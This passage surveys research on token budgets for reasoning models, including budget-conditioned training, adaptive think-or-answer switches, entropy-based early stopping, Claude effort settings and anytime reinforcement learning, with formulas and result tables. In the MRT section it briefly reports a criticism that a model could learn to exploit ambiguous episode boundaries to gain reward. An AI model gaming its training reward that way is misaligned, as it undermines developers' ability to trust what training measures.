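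With GPT-4o-mini, TALE cut the average output on GSM8K from 318 tokens to 77, and accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.5%. On college-level mathematics, it cut output from 676 tokens to 260, but accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. In another test, doubling the estimated limit raised accuracy from 67.3% to 72.7% and average output from 211 to 280 tokens.

Models often overshot the stated number. In one example, GPT-4o-mini estimated 26 tokens for a question about a ship's return journey and then used 68. A very low limit can also produce longer output than a moderate one. For a question about a week of after-work activities, the model wrote 258 tokens with no limit, 86 with a limit of 50, and 157 with a limit of 10. Han and colleagues call this rebound token elasticity and suggest that the model ignores a limit it cannot meet. When they set limits at 1/32 and 1/16 of the normal length, the average output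 was about 222 tokens in both cases, so a scheduler that halved a limit in this range would save few or no tokens.

The model's estimates were somewhat informative. For each question, Han and colleagues took the token limits that still gave a correct answer and picked out the one-third that actually used the fewest tokens. The model's estimate fell in that range 60.6% of the time, whereas a random choice among those limits would do so about a third of the time.

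Muennighoff and colleagues ran a test at several settings and measured adherence as the share of settings at which token use stayed within the limit. Budget forcing scored 100%, but stating a token limit in the prompt scored only 40%, because s1-32B could not reliably count tokens even after being trained to. Limiting the number of reasoning steps scored 60%. When the model had fewer steps, it made each one longer, so its total token use hardly changed.

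### Training on a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to make the stated length count. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each training problem, with targets drawn at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens, and used this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|.

The penalty, α, is 0.0003 per token, so missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer then scores 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. The penalty applies to answers that are too short as well as too long, so the resulting model, L1-Exact, learns to use its full token target even when it could finish sooner.

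A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. Its reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [α × (limit − actual length) + 0.5], with the bracket kept between 0 and 1.

A correct answer that just meets the limit earns a reward of 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The limit is soft because the penalty for exceeding it is gradual. L1-Max often matched or beat L1-Exact with as little as half the tokens.

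At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing applied to the model they started from. Accuracy still depended on length. On the 2025 AIME, L1-Exact solved 12.3% of problems with a target of 1,024 tokens, compared with 22.5% in the main test. In one example with a target of 512 tokens, it added 104,976 and 186,624 and got 391,600 instead of 291,600, which led to a wrong answer. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, checked the sum's square root and answered correctly.

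L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but answers that were too long or too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this problem, was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at high limits. Control was weaker outside mathematics, where the average length missed the target by 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on general-knowledge questions. Control can also weaken on difficult problems. Li, Dong and colleagues trained their own copy of L1-Max from a different model and gave it a limit of 3,600 tokens, but it averaged 5,214 on the 2025 AIME.

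### Reporting what is left

L1 receives its limit only once, at the start. In *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a program inserts a special token into the reasoning after each eighth of the budget to show the model how much remains. Each token stands for a fraction of the budget, so the same few tokens work for any limit.

Training on 41,000 worked examples first teaches the model what the tokens mean. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers (weight 0.7), proper format (0.15) and a length close to the limit (0.15). The length reward falls 16 times as steeply above the limit as below it and reaches zero when an answer is 25% over the limit. Training starts with limits of 6,000 tokens, works down to 2,000 and ends with a mixture of limits.

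Wen and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They stopped the reasoning at the limit and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer, so the accuracy figures include runs that did not finish on their own:

| Token limit | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, accuracy | 81.6% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| MATH500, finished within the limit | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |
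| AIME 2024, accuracy | 16.3% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| AIME 2024, accuracy of the original model | 14.8% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 28.9% |

At 2,000 tokens, one run in five still hit the limit. Training on short limits made a large difference, since a version trained only with 6,000-token limits finished within 2,000 tokens in just 47% of runs. Accuracy on MATH500 and the AMC, another mathematics contest, averaged 4.2 points higher than the original model's. On the AIME, there was almost no gain above 2,000 tokens. Knowing the remaining budget does not help much if the model has no short solution to the problem.

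Eight reminders spaced at fractions of the token limit worked better than no reminders, and better than more frequent reminders every 50 or 250 tokens.

### Letting the model write the limit

SelfBudgeter combines TALE's estimate with training. Before solving a problem, the model writes a token budget, which it then tries to follow. A user can fill in the budget instead, and an outside scheduler could do the same.

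The reward penalises a budget that exceeds the length of the original model's correct answer to the same problem. If the original model got the problem wrong, any budget is acceptable, because nobody knows how many tokens a correct answer would take. The solution's length must also fall within a set margin of the budget, or the length reward drops to its minimum. Within the margin, the reward is highest for the shortest correct answers and the longest wrong ones, which encourages the model to work longer on problems it is getting wrong. Every correct answer receives at least as much reward as any wrong one.

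The 1.5-billion-parameter version of SelfBudgeter cut average length on MATH500 from 5,327 tokens to 2,327 and raised accuracy from 74.9% to 78.5%. On the 2025 AIME, length fell from 14,444 tokens to 4,288 and accuracy from 22.2% to 21.1%. The copy of L1-Max, which used the same limit for every problem instead of choosing one for each as SelfBudgeter did, scored 76.7% and 17.9% on these two tests. The comparison with the original model is less informative because SelfBudgeter was also trained on additional mathematics problems, which alone could have raised its accuracy.

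With a budget for one problem, the model sets a token limit before it starts, instead of choosing the length freely as it reasons. A scheduler can use it to plan if the limit is a good estimate of the tokens needed.

### Steering by the predicted remaining length

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, leave the model unchanged and train a small predictor to work alongside it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The predictor estimates, for each of these tokens, how much reasoning would follow it. Budget guidance then multiplies two probabilities:

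new weight of a token = the model's probability for it × the chance of finishing within the remaining budget if the model writes it.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of starting its next paragraph with "Alternatively" and a 30% chance of starting it with "Therefore". If its chances of finishing in time are 20% after "Alternatively" and 80% after "Therefore", multiplying each pair of chances gives weights of 0.14 and 0.24. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, "Therefore" has a 63% chance. The method makes this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph, which adds about 0.6% to the running time of a model with 7 billion parameters.

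The comparison of budget guidance with budget forcing used similar average reasoning lengths, at most about half the normal length. With Qwen3-8B on MATH500, budget guidance scored 93.0% with 2,062 reasoning tokens, and budget forcing scored 90.2% with 2,545. On the 2024 AIME, both used about 4,000 tokens, and budget guidance scored 50.0% to budget forcing's 43.3%. That is a difference of only two problems, but budget guidance scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and mathematics test, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

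Neither method came close to Qwen3-8B's unrestricted AIME score of 73.3%, for which it used 13,660 tokens. Steering can reduce the waste, but some problems need more tokens. Steering also changes only the odds of each token, so a strict limit still requires a hard cap. And it requires access to the model's internal state and token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Dividing one problem's budget

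The parts of a problem have to share its token limit. *Plan and Budget* (2025) treats a problem as a series of sub-questions with different levels of uncertainty. The model first writes out the sub-questions, and each then gets part of the limit. A decay schedule gives earlier sub-questions larger shares because uncertainty about how to proceed tends to be highest at the start.

The paper scores methods by E³, which is the square of the accuracy in per cent divided by the average number of tokens. On one task that measures overlap with a reference text, adding an overall limit to a planned solution changed the task score from 42.27 to 42.68 and cut the average from 844 tokens to 711, so E³ rose from 2.12 to 2.56. Squaring gives accuracy more weight, but E³ still goes up if a method halves its tokens and its accuracy falls from 90% to 65%. E³ also doesn't measure how much the saved tokens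 could help on other problems.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Economically*, argue that TALE's single limit ignores differences between the steps of a solution. They train a classifier to predict whether a problem needs a short, medium or long solution, and the prompt then asks for a matching number of steps, such as three or four. A second stage of training teaches the model to shorten easy steps more than hard ones. To keep the step counts meaningful, they restrict the average number of words per step in the classifier's training examples. Without such a restriction, a model could pack more tokens into each step, as s1-32B did.

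Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, divide a problem's budget between writing new solutions and comparing the ones already written. After each solution, their method chooses one of three actions:

- **Return** the leading answer if enough of the solutions agree on it.
- **Generate** another solution if recent ones are still producing new answers.
- **Compare** existing answers if there are at least two, recent solutions have added few new ones, and a comparison fits in the budget.

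To compare two answers, the same model reads one solution for each and picks the better one. It does this up to three times, with the two solutions in random order, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first.

The limit is strict and covers prompts as well as output. Before each call, the program adds the prompt's length and the maximum output length to the tokens already used, and it makes the call only if the total is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the program has used 2,700. A new solution with a 300-token prompt and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens could bring the total to 4,024, so the program won't start it. A comparison with a 900-token prompt and a four-token verdict would still fit.

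With Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 4,000 tokens, BOSS averaged 60.5% across four tests, and TALE averaged 59.1%. Most of BOSS's advantage seems to come from comparing answers instead of counting votes. On the same solutions, a simple vote scored 58.4% and repeated comparisons scored 60.3%. Timing also matters, since a fixed split between generating and comparing scored 59.3%. The gains are one or two points, on a 2024 model not trained to produce long reasoning.

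### From one problem to several

With any of these controls, a scheduler can assign a number to each problem and expect the model's token use to change accordingly. The control doesn't have to be exact for each problem if many problems share the budget, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 problems have equal limits and the model's token use differs from each limit by an independent random amount, typically 18%. The error in the total is about 2%, compared with about 7% for six problems. Consistent overshoot or undershoot doesn't cancel, so the average error matters most for a large batch, while a short exam also needs good control of each answer.

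None of these methods compares one problem with another. In the earlier example with a shared budget of 12,000 tokens, a model that set each limit separately might reasonably allow 2,000 tokens for A and 8,000 each for B and C. That exceeds the budget by 6,000, and identifying B as the one to cut requires comparing it with the other problems.

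## Letting the model decide how long to think

A user or scheduler often doesn't know what token limit to set, so researchers have trained models to choose how much to reason about each problem. In most of these methods, the model chooses between reasoning at length and writing out a solution immediately. A direct solution can still include a lot of working. In *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2,190 tokens on AIME problems when it answered directly and 12,073 when it reasoned first.

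### How AdaptThink trains the switch

Zhang and colleagues used that model and a 7-billion-parameter version, both of which normally reason on every problem. Such a model answers directly if the end-of-reasoning marker is placed at the start of its response. In a pilot study on MATH500, the larger model's direct answers were about as accurate as its reasoned ones on the three lowest difficulty levels, and slightly more accurate on the lowest.

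Training aims for as many direct answers as possible, on condition that accuracy does not fall below the original model's. To combine the aim and the condition, Zhang and colleagues give each response a score:

score = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + (δ if direct, otherwise 0) − the original model's success rate on the problem.

The original success rate comes from 16 attempts at each problem before training. Direct answers become more common on a problem only if their average score is positive and higher than the average for reasoning. In other words, the success rate of direct answers plus δ has to exceed both the success rate with reasoning and the original success rate. The main experiments use a δ of 0.05. Three invented problems show the effect, assuming that the success rate with reasoning equals the original one:

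| Problem | Success with reasoning | Direct success | Direct success plus δ | Favoured mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 93% | 98% | Direct |
| Hard but solvable | 60% | 20% | 25% | Reasoning |
| Nearly hopeless | 3% | 0% | 5% | Direct |

The switch depends on how much reasoning would help, which is little when a problem is easy or too hard for the model to solve. The accuracy condition is also not guaranteed to hold, because Zhang and colleagues fix δ in advance instead of adjusting it until the condition is met. A large δ can therefore push accuracy below the original level.

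At the start of training, the model always reasons, so it would never produce a direct answer to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token. Half of the responses to each problem begin with the marker that ends reasoning, and the other half begin with a word that usually starts reasoning, such as "Alright". The model writes everything after that, and the training formula corrects for the forced choice. With this step, average length on MATH500 fell below 2,000 tokens, whereas without it the average fell only to about 3,500 and then rose again.

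After training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered directly 99.6% of the time on GSM8K, 76.6% on MATH500 and 6.3% on the 2024 AIME. Its accuracy rose by about two or three points on each test, but the training included 40,000 mathematics problems, which could have improved accuracy without any switch. Zhang and colleagues report a fairer comparison for the smaller model, which they also trained with no bonus for direct answers. That version scored 84.6% on GSM8K, 86.0% on MATH500 and 34.8% on the AIME. With a bonus (δ) of 0.05, the scores were 83.1%, 82.0% and 31.0%, so the extra savings lowered accuracy somewhat.

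### Labels, formats and tags

In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a similar switch into a large model at ByteDance. Another language model first labels each training prompt as needing reasoning or not. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, with separate penalties for skipping needed reasoning and for reasoning needlessly.

Training can break the switch between reasoning and answering directly. After a stage of training on mathematics, where reasoning nearly always helps, the model reasoned on almost all of 1,000 everyday prompts, although about half were labelled as needing no reasoning. Lou and colleagues prevented this by excluding the token that makes the choice from the training calculation during that stage. The model's choices then matched 81.3% of the labels instead of 50.6%.

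Across 15 benchmarks, one version reasoned on 53.3% of the problems and scored 62.8 on average. A model that always reasoned scored 65.0, and one that never did scored 47.7. On real user traffic, the same version reasoned on 3.18% of mobile requests and cut the average response from 377 tokens to 117, but the traffic figures don't measure answer quality.

Lou and colleagues also had an earlier version of the model write a short assessment of each question before choosing. This raised agreement with the labels from 79.5% to 85.8%, but they dropped the idea because the assessment used tokens on every request, including the great majority that needed no reasoning.

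*ARM* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) lets the model answer in one of four formats: a bare answer, a short explanation, a piece of code or long reasoning. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model settled on long reasoning within about ten training steps because that format was the most accurate. To prevent this, ARM multiplies the reward for a correct answer by the total number of sampled answers divided by the number in the same format. For example, a correct short explanation earns eight times the usual reward if it is the only one among eight answers. The multiplier shrinks to 1 by the end of training, so the reward then depends only on correctness.

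The 7-billion-parameter ARM model averaged 72.0% across seven tests, using 766 tokens per answer. When Wu and colleagues forced it to use long reasoning every time, it scored 74.5% with 1,047 tokens. They also tried generating an answer in each of the three short formats and reasoning at length only if the answers disagreed. On the 2025 AIME, the short answers always disagreed, so this approach used 7,973 tokens per problem. Going straight to long reasoning used 4,130 and was just as accurate. *ARM2* (2025) extends ARM to images, with five formats and a penalty for length.

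In *AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model starts each response with a tag, "Easy" or "Hard". During training, a problem counts as easy if enough of the model's 16 attempts at it succeed. The model earns a reward for choosing the right tag, and another for brevity if it chose "Easy". A problem the model has almost no chance of solving therefore counts as hard and gets long reasoning, whereas AdaptThink's rule would favour a direct answer. When problems share a budget, AdaptThink's rule is better for such a problem, because spending more tokens on it would gain almost nothing.

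AdaCtrl used 91% fewer tokens on GSM8K than a model trained only on long reasoning. Most of the saving came from the examples in the first stage of training, half of which were short. A model trained on the same examples and then rewarded only for correct answers averaged 370 tokens, compared with 349 for AdaCtrl. The tag and brevity rewards contributed more to accuracy on hard problems, adding 4.6 points on the 2025 AIME.

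### Stopping when the answer seems settled

A model that chooses its mode at the start has only the question to go on. Early stopping uses evidence from the reasoning itself, and it can work without any training. Yan, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EntroCut*, base their stopping rule on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the model's probability for each. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The rule works as follows:

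1. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", which usually opens a fresh round of checking, a program interrupts it.
2. The program adds the marker that ends the reasoning phase and the words "So the final answer is", and the model generates a few more tokens.
3. If the average entropy of those tokens is at or below a threshold, the reasoning ends and the model writes its solution. Otherwise the reasoning continues.

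The entropy threshold for stopping was 0.15 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.225 for a 7-billion-parameter one on most tests. If a model is choosing between two tokens, a 97% to 3% split has an entropy of 0.13 (using natural logarithms), which is low enough to stop either model. A 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.33, so both would continue. The trial answers added at most 124 tokens per problem.

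On the 2025 AIME, the rule cut the larger model's average token use from 14,319 to 9,555, and accuracy fell from 42.3% to 38.1%. The entropy signal accounted for little of this result. Stopping the reasoning at a fixed length gave 37.0% with almost the same number of tokens, and the 1.1-point difference could be due to chance. Letting the model keep working on the problem while writing its solution mattered far more. When Yan and colleagues made it answer immediately after the reasoning ended, accuracy dropped to 17.2%.

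Yan and colleagues rank methods by dividing the relative saving in tokens by the relative loss of accuracy, so the ratio becomes very large when the loss is close to zero. The smaller model's average ratio of 12.4 comes mainly from two tests on which it lost less than half a point. The separate figures for accuracy and tokens are therefore more informative.

An entropy rule also provides no way to abandon a problem. A stuck model tends to remain uncertain, so it keeps reasoning until it reaches some other limit. When several problems share a budget, those may be the tokens most worth moving to other problems.

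### Savings on easy and hard problems

The savings from these methods depend heavily on how hard the test is, and also on what the methods are compared with. ARM's figures are for a majority vote over eight answers, with tokens counted per answer.

| Method | Compared with | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, 7B | The original model | GSM8K: 55% fewer tokens, +3.1 points | AIME 2024: 17% fewer, +2.1 points |
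| AdaptThink, 1.5B | The original model | GSM8K: 51% fewer, +4.1 points | AIME 2024: 45% fewer, +1.6 points |
| ARM, 7B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GSM8K: 60% fewer, −1.1 points | AIME 2025: 8% more, no change |
| AdaCtrl, 7B | Training on long reasoning only | GSM8K: 91% fewer, +2.1 points | AIME 2025: 12% fewer, +1.7 points |
| EntroCut, 7B | The original model | MATH500: 26% fewer, −1.0 points | AIME 2025: 33% fewer, −4.2 points |

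The three methods that choose a mode at the start generally save the most tokens on problems where reasoning helps least, so comparing the two modes' accuracy directly is misleading. *Learning When to Think* (2025) also trains a model to choose a mode at the start. In one of its tests, direct answers were right 90.1% of the time and reasoned answers only 56.4%, because the model had sent the harder problems to reasoning.

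Large token savings on hard tests can mean that a model is skipping reasoning it needs. When Zhang and colleagues raised the bonus δ to 0.1, the smaller AdaptThink model answered 83.5% of AIME attempts directly. It used 43% fewer tokens than the version with no bonus, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%. AdaCoT's most sparing version reasoned on only 32% of the everyday prompts labeled as needing reasoning, and its average benchmark score was 59.7. Forcing AdaCtrl to use the "Easy" tag on the 2025 AIME cut its average token use from 15,749 to 896 and its accuracy from 19.2% to 10.0%.

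Whether giving up is a mistake depends on how else the tokens could be used. Raising δ from 0 to 0.1 lowered AdaptThink's accuracy by about 2 points on the AIME and about 6 points on MATH500 for every 1,000 tokens saved per problem. If the two tests had shared a budget, cutting back on the AIME would have lost less accuracy for the same number of tokens saved. These figures are rough because each value of δ required a separate training run and the scores don't change smoothly from one value to the next.

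### Effort settings in Claude

Anthropic's Claude models have an adaptive thinking mode, in which the model judges for each request whether to reason and for how long. On Claude Fable 5.2, developers cannot turn this mode off or set a separate number of reasoning tokens, but they can choose among five effort levels: `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`. Anthropic's *Effort* guide describes the level as a signal, not a strict budget, so a model at low effort still reasons about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level.

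Developers can combine effort with two other controls:

| Control | What it covers | Limit or hint |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | All output, including reasoning and tool calls | Hint |
| `max_tokens` | Reasoning and answer in one request | Hard cap |
| Task budget | All work on one user message, including tool results | Hint |

All reasoning tokens are billed as output. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even if the customer sees only a summary or nothing, and OpenAI also charges for its hidden reasoning. In one sample record, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning. Earlier reasoning that stays in a conversation is billed again as input on later requests.

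Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2 suggests that raising the effort level brings diminishing returns. Most of the gain in capability comes by `high`, the default. Above that, gains are uneven, and `max` often adds little over `xhigh` but costs more. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic warns that low effort in long agent prompts makes the model more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

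The levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reason for different lengths at the same level, and the default on Claude Opus 5.5 is one level lower than on Opus 5. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers test several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models.

### One price for every request

When a model judges each request alone, its token use can depend on the request and the settings, but not on other problems. Over a long stream of requests, the best it can do is weigh the expected benefit of more tokens against a fixed value per token. This is the same calculation as with the shadow price, except that the shadow price changes with the budget and the other problems, while training and the effort setting determine the fixed value.

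The earlier example with problems A, B and C shows the drawback. With a penalty of 0.07 of expected score per 1,000 tokens, the model would use 2,000 tokens on A, 4,000 on B and 8,000 on C, whatever the budget. If the budget is 12,000 tokens and the problems arrive in that order, C gets only 6,000. Assuming C is no more likely to be solved with 6,000 tokens than with 4,000, the score is 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.45. The best division scores 1.95, so the regret is 26%. If the budget is 20,000, the model scores 2.35 and leaves 6,000 tokens unused, though using all 20,000 could have raised the score to 2.70.

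Real switches may not even reward saving tokens at a consistent rate. AdaptThink gives every direct answer the same bonus, however many tokens it saves. For the smaller original model, answering directly saves about 700 tokens on an average GSM8K problem and 9,900 on an average AIME problem. A bonus of 0.05 therefore works out to about 0.07 per 1,000 tokens saved on GSM8K but only 0.005 on the AIME, which is far too little reward for saving tokens on long problems.

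A fixed effort level is much less of a problem for a service that answers thousands of similar requests a day. If the operator picks a level that brings total use close to the budget, the result can be close to the best division, because no single threshold has much effect. An outside program can also adjust the level as the load changes. On some platforms, Anthropic lets developers change the effort level from one message to the next, so a program could lower it when many problems are waiting. The program then compares the problems, while the model still receives one request at a time.

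The argument that assumes each extra token must bring a fixed minimum benefit does not hold for a model that can see how much of a shared budget remains. With a task budget, Claude receives a countdown, and Anthropic states that adaptive thinking scales down as the budget runs out. The same problem can then get fewer tokens because earlier work has used much of the budget, so in effect the minimum benefit rises. Anthropic's guide gives no measurements of how much the reasoning shrinks or how well the model chooses where to use fewer tokens.

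The countdown also restarts with each new user message, so problems sent in separate messages don't normally share a budget, although a cap on a whole session, such as the one Avilla describes, does cover them together. The model can weigh problems against one another only if they are part of the same task.

Even then, the model needs some idea of the work ahead as well as its remaining balance. In the example with 12,000 tokens, the countdown shows 10,000 when the model starts on B, which looks ample for a problem that needs 4,000. After B it shows 6,000, which is too few for C, and reasoning less at that point does not improve the chance of solving C. The model could have saved enough for C only by using less on B, so it needed to consider C before spending more than 2,000 tokens on B.

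## Training for a good answer at any stopping point

A solver that divides a shared budget as it works will sometimes have to stop before finishing a problem. The harm from stopping early depends on how well the model can answer from incomplete reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off models' reasoning at fixed fractions of its full length and made them answer. In most cases, ordinary reasoning models did better the later they stopped. On hard mathematics and programming problems, however, early stops could make the final answer up to ten times longer than usual, because the model carried on reasoning inside the answer. Stopping the reasoning early therefore saves tokens reliably only if the answer's length is also limited.

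Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, within one fixed token limit, and this can train a model to keep its reasoning near that length even when it is allowed more. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original at that limit, but 30.2 points lower with a limit of 64,000. At the larger limit, it used only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the original. A scheduler would gain almost nothing by giving such a model a larger share of the budget.

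### The anytime objective

Anytime training rewards a model for the answers it could give at several stopping points. Suppose the reasoning may stop at any of the limits b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, with probabilities P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ. The anytime objective is the expected reward over these stopping points:

P₁q(b₁) + P₂q(b₂) + … + Pₘq(bₘ)

Here q(b) is the chance of a correct answer from the first b tokens of reasoning, averaged over the training problems. If the limits are evenly spaced and equally likely, the objective is roughly the area under the response curve divided by its width.

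Two invented models show how this changes what training favours:

| Token limit | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Steady solver | 40% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 61% |

Training on the final answer alone favours the late solver, while the anytime objective strongly favours the steady one. Designers who care more about long runs can give later stops more weight. If the weights are proportional to the limits, the scores become 32% and 67%.

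Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that raising the anytime score should also raise final accuracy. They prove that the anytime score can't exceed final accuracy if the model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning. But this bound is loose, because with four equally likely limits, final accuracy can be anywhere from one to four times the anytime score. The late solver's final accuracy is four times its anytime score, and replacing it with the steady solver would triple the anytime score but lower final accuracy by 5 points.

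### How AnytimeReasoner assigns credit

In AnytimeReasoner, a training method by Qi and colleagues, the model writes eight runs of reasoning for each training problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long. A program cuts every run at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and prompts for an answer, much as in budget forcing. The model writes four answers of at most 128 tokens from each cut, and the share of correct answers is the score at that cut.

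The model isn't given its stopping point in advance, so it can't use a shorter method when the limit is tight, as it could in budget-conditioned generation. But a scheduler can grant more tokens later, and the model can continue from where it left off.

Training uses separate signals for reasoning and answering, although one model normally does both. The "thinking policy" writes the reasoning, and the "summary policy" turns that reasoning, which may be incomplete, into an answer. The summary policy is trained equally at all four cuts, even if the reward for the reasoning gives some cuts more weight.

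The usual baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several responses to a problem and compares each response's score with the group's average. In the version that Qi and colleagues used, every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's score minus that average. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

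Budget Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the method in AnytimeReasoner, gives different parts of the reasoning different advantages. Let sⱼ be the score at cut j. For tokens in the segment that ends at cut j,

advantage = Rⱼ − Vⱼ, where Rⱼ = Pⱼsⱼ + … + Pₘsₘ.

Rⱼ counts only the rewards that come after the segment, because a token can't affect earlier answers. Vⱼ is a baseline, an estimate of how much reward to expect anyway:

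Vⱼ = (j − 1)/m × own baseline + (m − j + 1)/m × group baseline.

- The **own baseline** is a weighted average of the run's scores at earlier cuts, multiplied by Pⱼ + … + Pₘ. Recent cuts count more.
- The **group baseline** is the average of Rⱼ over all the runs on the same problem.

Suppose one run's answers are all wrong at the first two cuts and all right at the last two. The group's average scores at the four cuts are 20%, 40%, 50% and 70%. With equal probabilities, and each earlier cut counting half as much as the next, the calculation gives:

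| Segment (tokens) | 0–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | 4,000–6,000 | 6,000–8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the end of the segment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later reward, R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Baseline, V | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Advantage | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The third segment, in which the answer becomes correct, gets the most credit, and the last gets little. GRPO would give every token in this run the same credit, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, including any that only recheck the answer.

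The baseline also makes training less noisy. The training signal varies from run to run, and subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the token being scored reduces this variance without changing what training favours on average. The better the baseline predicts the later reward, the more noise it removes. Early in a run, the other runs on the same problem predict that reward best. Later, once the runs have diverged, a run's own recent scores predict it better. Qi and colleagues confirmed this shift by measuring how closely each baseline tracked the later reward. BRPO's combination of the two left less variance than GRPO's baseline, especially late in long runs.

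### Results against GRPO

Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 40,315 mathematics problems. They then tested it at 32 limits, from 250 to 8,000 tokens. The figures below are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training | Average over all limits | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, rewarding reasoning only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
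| AnytimeReasoner, more weight on later cuts | 45.6% | 52.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With equal weights, AnytimeReasoner beat GRPO by an average of 3.0 points across all token limits. When the reward for reasoning counted only the last stopping point, the lead was still 1.9 points. Most of the gain therefore came from practice at answering and from the better baseline. Rewarding the reasoning at several stopping points added the other 1.1 points, with almost no loss at 8,000 tokens. The whole method increased training computation by less than 10%.

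Part of the improvement at low limits probably comes from shorter reasoning. Rewarding early answers made the model reason more briefly, even though the reward did not penalize length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared six other models and found that those with shorter reasoning generally lost less accuracy as token limits tightened.

Zavidnyi and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tried one part of this approach. They cut training runs at about 8,000 tokens and had the model answer from unfinished reasoning. The trained model scored 2.2 points lower than the original at 8,000 tokens and 1.6 points lower at 64,000. Their test, unlike their training, didn't force an answer at the limit, so a model that had learned to rely on forced answers had little chance to show a gain. They suggest that training with several limits might prevent the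 loss at large budgets. AnytimeReasoner does this, but Qi and colleagues didn't test it beyond its largest training limit.

### Rewarding progress in each segment

Qu and colleagues, whose cumulative regret measures slow progress on a single problem, developed a training method to reduce it. Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) adds a bonus to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The bonus depends on the progress in each episode of reasoning:

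progress = chance of a correct answer after the episode − chance before it.

If the chance of a correct answer rises from zero to 20%, 60% and then 85% over three episodes, their bonuses are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, each multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the bonus. An episode that rechecks an answer without improving it gets no bonus, and one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one gets a negative bonus.

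To estimate progress during reinforcement learning, a program stops the reasoning after a random number of episodes. The model then generates several continuations from that point, half with an immediate answer and half with more reasoning before the answer. If the continuations with more reasoning do better, the training favours continuing.

The three amounts in the example add up to 0.85, and they would even if all the progress came in the last episode. Unlike the anytime objective, the total therefore doesn't reward speed. MRT mainly changes which episode gets the credit. Qi and colleagues criticise it for considering only the next episode, since an episode can prepare a useful method without yet making the right answer more likely. They also point out that the boundaries between episodes are ambiguous, and that a model could learn to exploit this ambiguity.

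MRT raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 44.9% to 47.1%, and GRPO raised it to 46.0%, both starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues used. The gains were smaller in a later reproduction, CMU-AIRe's *MRT-offline*, at 1.20 points for MRT and 0.48 for GRPO, but their ratio was similar.

Qu and colleagues measured token efficiency by taking majority votes over repeated runs and comparing the total tokens needed for the same accuracy. MRT needed about a fifth of the original model's tokens on the 2024 AIME and a quarter on MATH500. It was 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as GRPO, so ordinary reinforcement learning would have provided most of the saving. These ratios depend on how many runs the vote needs, so they are weak evidence about stopping a single run early.

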